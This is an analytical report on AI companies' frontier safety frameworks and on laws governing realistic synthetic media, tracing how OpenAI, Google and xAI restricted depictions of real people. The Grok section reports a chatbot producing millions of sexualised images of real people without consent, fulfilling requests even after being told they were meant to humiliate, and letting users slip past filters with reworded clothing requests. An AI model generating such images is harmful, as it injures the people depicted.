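Frontier safety frameworks are the nearest thing AI companies have to device classes or drug schedules. These published policies set capability thresholds for a company's most advanced models and describe the safeguards each threshold requires. Five large developers have set thresholds for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, but none has set one for realism, likeness or impersonation. Several laws do refer to how real the output looks or to its medium, though most of them only require labels.

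### Which abilities have thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches High, and must also have safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical.

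These thresholds affect what OpenAI does. The company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both cyber and biological risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). After deciding in August that its Astra model might be Critical for cyber risk, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

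Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list that also includes harmful manipulation. The 2025 versions of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* cover mostly the same areas.

| Company | Abilities or risks with thresholds | Closest to deceptive media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Persuasion, until April 2025 |
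| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, evading oversight, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | None |
| xAI (2025) | Weapons and cyber misuse, loss of control | None |

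OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability help explain why likeness is missing. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Abuse of a person's likeness arguably does well on several of these criteria, since researchers can measure how convincing a fake is, cheap generators have made fakes far easier to make, and a victim feels the humiliation at once.

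OpenAI's framework leaves out likeness because it covers only severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At $10,000 per victim, voice-clone fraud would need 10 million victims to reach even $100 billion. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. That is a fair reason for the exclusion, but likeness then has no threshold in any OpenAI policy unless the company writes one separately.

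### What happened to persuasion

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion. It allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The GPT-4o system card rated the model's text just above the threshold for medium and its voice as low, so OpenAI was testing the two media separately against the same threshold.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, saying that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead assigns the risk to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The old threshold would have done little to protect the man's colleague anyway, because a picture of her in a hotel bar can hurt her without persuading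 anyone of a political view.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought back a related risk, harmful manipulation, in a second policy written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each of the other three risks, with a description and examples for each tier, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, which investigators can often recognise from the way many accounts behave together, but less sense for sexual images, because a single image does the harm.

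Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025 and still describes it as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and if severe harm could reasonably result. To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour.

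The reference to interactions excludes most of what image and video generators do. If someone posts a fake video of a politician and a million people watch it, none of them has interacted with the model. A live avatar that talked people into handing over their savings might count, whether it looked realistic or like a cartoon. Modality has a minor role in Google's framework. Google considers it, along with characteristics such as size and benchmark scores, when deciding whether a new version has changed enough to need a full reassessment. Adding video could therefore lead to new tests, but the thresholds would be the same.

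### How a biology threshold reached an image model

In April 2026, OpenAI applied High-level safeguards to a model in its Images series for the first time, because of biological risk rather than the realism of its pictures. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject.

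Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the pictures and found that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI did not test the model for cyberattacks or AI self-improvement because it reasoned that an image model can't write and run code.

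OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model were High. It adapted its biological safety policy to images and had its safety reasoning model apply the new version to every input and output. It assembled 772 images that violate the policy to test this filter. It reported that the filter's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters, but it did not publish either figure. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the rules, so measuring it also requires harmless images that the filter might wrongly flag, and OpenAI did not describe any. The company also fed the filter's results into its existing search for users who repeatedly seek help with biological weapons.

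For Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI used a different test. It gave the image model questions on biology and cyberattacks that it had written for language models, and had the model draw a picture showing its working and a final answer. Graders marked only the final answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 crossed the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

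This doesn't show that Images 2.5 is less capable in biology than Images 2.0. The expert judged whether a picture could help a novice, while the later test measured how well the model answered set questions. A model could get most of the questions wrong and still draw one accurate diagram of a dangerous procedure. OpenAI would have had to give both models the same test to compare them.

Keeping the safeguards was still sensible. OpenAI already restricts biological help from its GPT-5.6 models, and if the rules for images were weaker, someone who was refused written instructions could ask for an infographic of the same steps. The decision also fits the company's stated practice of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. In effect, the trigger for the image safeguards was doubt about whether the model was dangerous, a much looser condition than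 the framework's.

The doubt was about accurate information, so even a plain line drawing could put a model over the biology threshold if it showed the right steps, while a photorealistic picture of a laboratory with nonsense labels could not. OpenAI also warns in both models' system cards, in almost the same words, that each model is more realistic than the one before it and could make deepfakes more convincing. But it reports no expert assessment of how convincing the deepfakes are and no level of realism at which its safeguards against them would change.

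### How much the thresholds leave to judgement

The biology threshold is more specific than "heightened realism", but a reader still has to decide how much help is "meaningful". OpenAI narrows this down with automated tests, setting in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The final decision also depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

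Outside commentators have criticised this discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance misuse safeguards must provide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

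How a lab responds when a model reaches a threshold can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it publicly acknowledges doing so, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google likewise considers what other public models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two equally capable models might therefore get different safeguards because different competing models were available when they were released.

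Companies can write more exact rules. xAI's 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone using the same prompts and the same grader would agree on whether a model passes. The limit applies to how often safeguards fail rather than to what a model is capable of, but a company could set a similar one for sexual edits of real people's photographs. xAI had not done so when users began asking Grok for these edits a few months later.

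### Usage policies have no trigger

Usage policies cover many of the harms that the frameworks omit by banning kinds of content and conduct regardless of what the model can do. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 policies banned non-consensual intimate content and the use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

The first ban covers even a crude sexual drawing of the man's colleague. The second covers the hotel bar picture if he passes it off as a photograph, but if he sends it round with a note saying he made it with AI, he could argue that nobody was confused.

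A ban of this kind applies from the day a model is released, without requiring a test to show that the model is dangerous enough. But because the ban is the same for weak and strong models, it doesn't require the company to do more when realism improves. The company may choose to improve its filters or check more accounts, but users can't predict from the policy when it would do so.

### Legal tests of appearance and medium

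The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition requires both likeness and realism, but it doesn't specify who must be deceived. This matters because older viewers in Kim and Kim's portrait study were much worse at spotting fakes than younger ones.

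Article 50 of the Act uses this definition for only one of its two main duties on synthetic media. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work and doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so it probably wouldn't cover the man who sends a picture of his colleague to the office. The other duty requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, whether or not the output looks real. Tools that don't substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt, which would cover brightening a holiday photo but not moving someone into a bar.

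The Act as adopted sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A generated image counts only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it indistinguishable from an authentic picture of that individual. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing reported images within 48 hours.

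This test would exclude a sexual cartoon of the colleague, even if everyone in the office recognised her. The test is unclear about a photorealistic image with a visible "made with AI" caption. One reader might treat the caption as part of the image, making it distinguishable from a photograph, while another might disregard the caption because the body still looks real. The Act covers visual depictions, not voice clones. It also doesn't require a company to strengthen its generator's safeguards as the output becomes more realistic, because the crime is publishing the image or threatening to.

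China's rules depend more on the medium and on what the product does. The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. Services that could confuse the public, such as those that imitate voices or swap faces, must also add a noticeable label. A video needs one on its opening frame and around the player, while an audio clip needs a spoken or rhythmic signal at the start, the end or a suitable point in between.

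An older Chinese regulation, in force since January 2023, has a trigger based on control. If a service lets users edit faces or voices, it must prompt them to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. This duty applies regardless of how realistic the results are.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool, embed hidden information about the origin of images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible label. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from January 2027.

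### Which triggers two readers would apply alike

Two people working separately from the same product, test results and rule texts would probably agree about the rules that depend on plain facts about the product, and disagree more often about those that depend on an effect on people.

| Trigger | What the readers have to decide | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million monthly users (California) | How many people use it | High |
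| Lets users edit faces or voices (China) | Whether it has the feature | High |
| Generates audio, images, video or text (EU marking duty) | Which media it produces, and whether an edit is substantial | High, except for light edits |
| Indistinguishable to a reasonable person (US) | Whether the image would pass as a photograph | High for clear cases, low for stylised or captioned images |
| Meaningful help to novices (OpenAI, biology) | How much help is meaningful | Moderate |
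| Falsely appears authentic to a person (EU deep fake) | Which viewers count, and how many must be fooled | Moderate |
| Systematically and substantially changes beliefs (Google) | Which contexts count, and how large a change | Low |
| "Heightened realism" (OpenAI) | How much realism calls for which safeguard | Very low |

The two legal tests of realism could be made much more exact. A rule might count a model's output as indistinguishable if a specified group of viewers called it fake at most five percentage points more often than they called genuine material fake. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real frame would have met that condition, since viewers called them fake 25.2% of the time, compared with 24% for genuine material. The average for all seven generators would not have met it. Courts would still need a separate test for individual pictures,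 because a model that usually fails to fool people may still produce an image that does.

An exact trigger can still cover the wrong products. California's million-user threshold would cover a cartoon generator with two million users but might miss the small, heavily abused voice cloner from the previous section. User numbers are a reasonable basis for labelling rules, because popular services produce most of the material that needs labels, but they are a poor guide to whether a product can copy a particular woman's face.

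China's consent rule applies when a product accepts a face or a voice. This is a better trigger because it is easy to check and closely connected to the abuse of people's likenesses. But the safeguard is weak, because the service has to prompt users to get consent, and a user can ignore the prompt and upload a colleague's photograph anyway.

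## Did OpenAI's controls tighten as its models became more realistic?

Only some of OpenAI's controls tightened as its models became more realistic. The company has published the terms of its image, video and voice releases over several years, so outsiders can compare each model's rules with those for the previous one. Over that time, OpenAI improved its filters and added provenance signals that are harder to remove. It also relaxed several rules on depicting real people, in one case on the day it released a more realistic model.

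### The early limits

OpenAI's early image generators, DALL·E 2 (2022) and DALL·E 3 (2023), had safeguards meant to block every picture of a public figure, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The ban covered both a harmless cartoon of a president and a fake photograph of his arrest.

OpenAI was more cautious with voices. In March 2024, it previewed Voice Engine, which could copy a speaker's voice, but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. It required these partners to get the original speaker's explicit approval and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. It also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. Three months later, it still had not committed to a wide release.

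OpenAI released Sora, its first public video generator, to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024 and said it could create realistic videos from text (*Sora is here*, 2024). OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the restrictions. Users had to be at least 18, and only a pilot group could upload photos or videos of people, under close monitoring. OpenAI rejected uploads that showed minors. When a prompt named a public figure, a language model rewrote it to remove the name.

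OpenAI had evidence for limiting uploads. Before the release, outside testers found that people could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake material, and that the filters needed strengthening to stop this. But artists in the early trial valued being able to start from a picture of a real person, so the company ran a pilot instead of banning such uploads completely.

Every Sora video carried C2PA metadata and, by default, a visible moving watermark. OpenAI let paying users download videos without the visible watermark because artists said it interfered with their work.

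### Photorealism arrived as a ban was lifted

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI listed photorealism among the new risks because some of the output could look like a photograph. The new generator also followed detailed instructions and could transform pictures that users supplied, so users' control over the output increased along with its realism.

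On the same day, OpenAI replaced its blanket ban on pictures of public figures with an opt-out for adult public figures. It still tried to block sexual, hateful and some violent pictures of them, and any photorealistic picture of a public figure who was a minor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the policy as "much more permissive than for DALL-E". An opt-out protects less than a ban because it works only for people who know about it and use it.

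Users could also edit photographs of private adults, so the man from the earlier sections could now ask ChatGPT to put his colleague in a hotel bar. OpenAI did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, and it enforced this with a classifier that caught 97% of the photorealistic children in its test set. About one in five of the pictures it labelled as children did not show a photorealistic child. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting more refusals of harmless edits in return for fewer misses.

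### Sora 2 started strict

In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called its September 2025 video model "more physically accurate, realistic, and more controllable than prior systems". The model also added synchronised speech and sound. Realism, control and the range of modalities had therefore all increased, and most of the rules on real people became stricter, as the proposition predicts.

In the model's system card, OpenAI said it would start with a limited number of invitations. It barred everyone from uploading images that showed a photorealistic person, whereas the first Sora had allowed a pilot group to do so. It also barred text prompts for public figures and all video uploads. Real people could appear only if they had recorded themselves for the consent-based feature later called characters. Videos downloaded from the app or website carried a moving watermark as well as the C2PA metadata.

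Developers who used OpenAI's API to build the model into other products faced similar limits. *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a release note from a company that offered the model in its own product, reports that the API rejected any input image with a human face.

OpenAI loosened one control, the age limit. The first Sora was for adults only, but teenagers could use Sora 2 with extra restrictions. It is also unclear whether invitations should count as a safeguard, because they gave OpenAI time to watch how people used the model but also limited how much computing power an expensive product consumed.

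OpenAI placed stricter limits on Sora 2 than on the image generator it offered at the time. In late 2025, a user could edit a photograph of a colleague in ChatGPT but could not upload it to Sora to animate her. Motion and sound might explain the difference, but realism alone can't, since both products could produce lifelike output.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed the upload rule. Users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and always added a watermark when users shared them. The first Sora had rejected photos that included children, but OpenAI now allowed them under even stricter filters.

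The model was the same one OpenAI had released under the stricter rule, so its realism gave no reason to change the rule in either direction. Although it was more realistic and controllable than the first Sora and also produced speech, it ended up with a looser rule on photographs of people than the first Sora had at launch.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026, one day after it published that description of the upload rule. It had withdrawn the first version in the United States on 13 March, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, a notice on its community forum. The app closed on 26 April. API customers had until 24 September, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown Unravels Disney Deal as Company Refocuses on AI Agents*.

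OpenAI's stated reasons for shutting down Sora were focus and computing power. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the world to help robots. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business and coding products before a possible stock market listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) also describes an effort to simplify the company's product range.

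Sora was expensive and losing popularity. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making videos for users, or about $5.5 billion a year. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure ended a deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reports that industry sources thought the product lagged behind its competitors.

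Withdrawal is the strictest control there is, but Sora's withdrawal is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to realism. OpenAI did not cite misuse as a reason, and it kept selling access through the API for about five months after the app closed, which a company would be unlikely to do if it had withdrawn the model as too dangerous. Sora had also caused alarm about deepfakes, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes, and that may have made it easier to give up.

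### "Heightened realism" in 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, five days before the Sora app closed. It made the model available to all ChatGPT users and to developers at once, and said the pictures would feel less AI-generated, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). In the system card, OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the model's "heightened realism" compared with its two previous image models could make deepfakes of real people, places and events more convincing.

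OpenAI kept the foundations of its earlier safeguards and improved several parts. It retrained the safety reasoning model, monitored more activity during and after generation, and added an invisible watermark alongside the C2PA metadata. It also applied the biological safeguards described in the previous section. It did not announce new limits on who could use the model or on editing photographs of adults.

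In September, OpenAI repeated the warning for Images 2.5, comparing the model with Images 2.0. Its new safeguards included analyzing the uploaded picture and prompt together to catch malicious edits, and using Google's SynthID as the watermark. In OpenAI's own tests, slightly less forbidden output got through than with Images 2.0, though the difference could have been due to chance.

The combined analysis is a sensible response to better editing, but OpenAI did not need a more realistic image model to think of it. In December 2024, the company described a similar check for the first Sora, whose filters considered uploads, prompts and outputs together. It listed the check for its image models 21 months later, when ChatGPT users had been able to edit photographs of adults for almost a year and a half.

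Images 2.6 followed in November 2026 with animated GIFs and more precise editing. OpenAI again released it across ChatGPT and the API, so ChatGPT users could make short, silent animations about six months after the Sora app closed. Use also grew, from the more than 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in September to 4 billion by November. If the filters had remained equally effective and the share of abusive requests had not changed, the number of forbidden images reaching users would have risen by up to a third in those two months.

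### Voices stayed restricted for longer

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live to ChatGPT users worldwide, including those on the free plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that people strongly preferred it to the older voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, including on how natural the conversation felt. But OpenAI gave ordinary users nine predefined voices rather than letting them copy a voice, and it added safeguards to stop the model imitating a real person. On 31 July, OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio and extended its public checking tool to audio files.

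OpenAI has therefore taken the proposition's approach furthest with voice. More than two years after the Voice Engine preview, most people still could not use an OpenAI product to clone a colleague's voice, though the company had had a model that could do it since late 2022.

The restriction loosened a little in September 2026, when GPT-Live-1 reached developers. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers have a wider selection of voices, and businesses can apply for custom ones through the sales team. Unlike a direct upload, an application lets OpenAI ask who the customer is and whose voice it wants to use. However, the announcement doesn't give the eligibility criteria, so outsiders can't tell how strict this control is.

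Developers can also use the model for phone calls, at $0.05 a minute for the voice component. A thousand ten-minute calls would cost $500, plus the cost of the text model. That is cheap enough for fraud that doesn't require imitating a specific person's voice, such as a fake call from a bank.

### The changes side by side

The table compares each release with the previous one in the same medium. "Unchanged" means that OpenAI announced no change.

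| Release | Who could use it | Real people | Provenance signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 and 3 (2022–2023) | Starting point: ChatGPT and API users for DALL·E 3 | Starting point: public figures blocked | Starting point: C2PA metadata on DALL·E 3 from 2024 |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Unchanged | Looser: adult public figures allowed unless they opt out | Unchanged |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Tighter: invisible watermark added |
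| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Unchanged | Tighter: photo and prompt analysed together | Tighter: SynthID, which the public can check |
| Images 2.6 (November 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Sora (December 2024) | Starting point: paying adults | Starting point: uploads of people for a pilot group | Starting point: C2PA metadata, and a visible watermark that paying users could drop |
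| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Tighter on numbers (invitations), looser on age (teenagers) | Tighter: no photos of people, only consenting characters | Tighter: moving watermark on downloads |
| Sora 2 upload rule (March 2026) | Unchanged | Looser: photos of people allowed after the user attests consent | Unchanged |
| Voice Engine (March 2024) | Starting point: trusted partners | Starting point: any speaker who approved | Starting point: watermark and disclosure to listeners |
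| GPT-Live in ChatGPT (July 2026) | Looser: ChatGPT users worldwide | Tighter: nine fixed voices | Tighter: SynthID from 31 July, which the public can check |
| GPT-Live-1 in the API (September 2026) | Looser: developers | Looser: custom voices on application | Unchanged |

Across the eight later rows, OpenAI tightened provenance four times and never loosened it. It tightened and loosened its treatment of real people three times each. These changes don't carry equal weight, because lifting a ban on all public figures affects far more requests than improving a filter. The counts still show that realism is a poor predictor of how OpenAI will treat real people. The company called both GPT-4o's images and Sora 2 more realistic than what came before, but it relaxed its rule on real people for GPT-4o and tightened it for Sora 2.

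### Better filters, or competition?

OpenAI said of the March 2026 change that it was enabling more creative expression as it continued to strengthen Sora's guardrails. This approach is reasonable for a new product, because a company that doesn't yet know how people will misuse a model can ban a whole category of requests and later replace the ban with a filter that blocks only the harmful ones. OpenAI had similarly described its first Sora pilot as a way to learn from early use before deciding on wider access.

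Bans and refusals can also block acceptable requests, an effect OpenAI measured for GPT-4o's image generator. On prompts written by outside testers, adding chat-model refusals to the other filters raised the safety score from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. Someone who values satire and history lessons could fairly conclude that the earlier ban on public figures was too strict.

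OpenAI's explanation for the March 2025 change, though, was mostly about who should decide what is allowed, not about filters. *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, from The Decoder, reports that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. BGR, a technology news site, quotes her as explaining that OpenAI created the opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. These arguments would apply equally if the filters had not improved.

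The filter explanation is also hard to check for Sora 2. When the model launched, OpenAI reported that its filters caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and let through 97.6% of harmless ones, yet it refused photographs of people at the time. OpenAI would need a newer result for videos made from uploaded photographs to show that better filters justified the later change, and it published none with the announcement. A better filter also wouldn't have solved the consent problem, since the man could still falsely attest that his colleague had agreed.

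Competition is the other obvious explanation. In March 2025, The Decoder suggested that xAI's looser rules might be pressing OpenAI to loosen its own. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* says the new image generator reportedly brought millions of people to ChatGPT, which showed the company how valuable a popular image tool was. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes the release of that generator's successor in December as part of a race with Google, during an internal "code red" at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the two companies traded first place on a public ranking of image models for most of early 2026, until Images 2.0 took a record lead.

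All this shows that OpenAI was under pressure, but not that the pressure changed a particular rule. The Sora change may have been a response to it, since downloads had fallen sharply by January and OpenAI was accepting photos of family and friends by March. The timing could also be a coincidence, because six months of experience with the model would have been enough to improve the filters. The best-documented case of demand loosening a control is a smaller one, the visible watermark on the first Sora, where OpenAI itself gave artists' complaints as the reason.

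Neither competition nor filters fully explain OpenAI's decisions. If competition had decided everything, OpenAI would probably have opened voice cloning to the public, since ElevenLabs and others already sold it. The company also justified its public-figure rule by appealing to users' freedom, which it would have had little reason to do if filters had decided everything. Demand seems to have influenced which controls OpenAI was willing to strengthen. It most consistently tightened invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata, which barely inconvenience honest users. It relaxed upload bans and visible watermarks, both of which annoy customers.

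OpenAI could have made the two explanations easier to tell apart by setting a condition in advance. It could have announced in September 2025, for example, that it would accept photographs of people once an outside test showed that its filters caught 99.5% of sexual videos made from them. If it had then allowed uploads after passing that test, better filters would be the natural explanation. If it had allowed them without passing, or lowered the pass mark as downloads fell, commercial pressure would be much more likely.

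## Do companies with similar models apply similar controls?

Google, xAI, ByteDance and the voice company ElevenLabs all offer generators that can reproduce a real person, but they restrict their use very differently. Google withheld a tool for changing what people say in videos, while xAI advertised a mode for making adult content. The realism of the generators explains little of this difference, and a company's business and the pressure it faces are better predictors of its rules.

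### Google held back speech editing

In May 2026 Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which makes and edits video with sound from any mix of text, pictures, audio and video. The model can change what a person says in existing footage, which could let someone replace one sentence of a politician's speech and leave the rest of the recording authentic. Google did respond to this greater control with a stricter safeguard. It restricted the ability "for now" while it studied how to offer it safely, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026).

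Google did let users make talking avatars of themselves, but they first had to record themselves saying a series of numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). If Google picks the numbers at random, an old recording of the victim is unlikely to contain the right sequence, though a criminal could try to produce it with another company's voice cloner. The check also applies only to avatars. Omni accepts ordinary photographs, and the model card gives no rule for pictures of other people, so it's unclear whether the man could start from a photo of his colleague.

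The card lists several kinds of safety test, including attacks by specialists from outside the development team, but gives no results. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes recall and unsafe-output rates for its image models. Google promised to publish capability results when it opened Omni to developers, but did not promise to publish safety results. Google puts a SynthID watermark on every Omni video, and anyone can check for it in the Gemini app, Chrome or Google Search.

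At launch, Omni made clips of up to 10 seconds and was available to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and for free in YouTube's video tools. In the app, Google limited the later Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes longer clips, to AI Ultra subscribers. Either caution or computing costs could explain the tighter limit.

Google has also applied different rules to a single model. Veo, its earlier line of video generators, has a setting that controls whether videos can show people. According to Google's 2025 developer documentation, Veo 3 could generate people of any age from text in most countries, but only adults in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. The model was equally realistic everywhere, so local law, or caution about it, more likely explains the difference. Veo 3 allowed only adults in every region when a video started from a picture, a stricter rule for an input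 that gives users more control.

### How the Grok episode unfolded

xAI's controls were looser from the start. In August 2025 the company introduced a "spicy" mode that let users of Grok, its chatbot, generate adult content, including full nudity. Grok also has a public account on X, the social network under the same ownership. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the account would post the edited picture in public. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, these requests escalated throughout December.

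On 31 December Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in The New York Times, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 3 January Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but the warning did not change the tool.

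On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Subscribers had made 22% of the images until then, so the number would have fallen by about 78% if they carried on as before. But Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, called the limit "a blunt instrument" (Fortune, 2026). *Grok’d*, by the British non-profit Centre for Information Resilience, argued that the limit could have one benefit, because billing details make abusers easier to identify and to keep out after a ban, provided that the company uses them.

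Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January. In mid-January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in countries where they were illegal.

The restrictions had a large effect on the public account. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in about half of the images it collected around the new year, but in under 10% on 13 and 14 January. The filter was still easy to get around. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

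The new limits also didn't extend to Grok's own app and website. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters asked the chatbot for sexualised images and warned it that the subjects did not consent. The reporters used photos of themselves, and Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*. In 17 cases it did so after a reporter had said the picture would be used to humiliate the person.

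xAI's age checks were weak too. CIR's analysts found that Grok's website asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box, and Common Sense Media (2026), an American children's advocacy group, judged that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform. The following month xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported.

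### How many images Grok made

Several groups estimated the scale of the abuse. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives figures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, extrapolated from a random sample.

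| Estimate by | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh, reported by Bloomberg | Those posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
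| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The last two totals differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. The Center classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither total separates pictures made without consent from pictures that people requested of themselves or of imaginary people. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that most users weren't editing their own photos.

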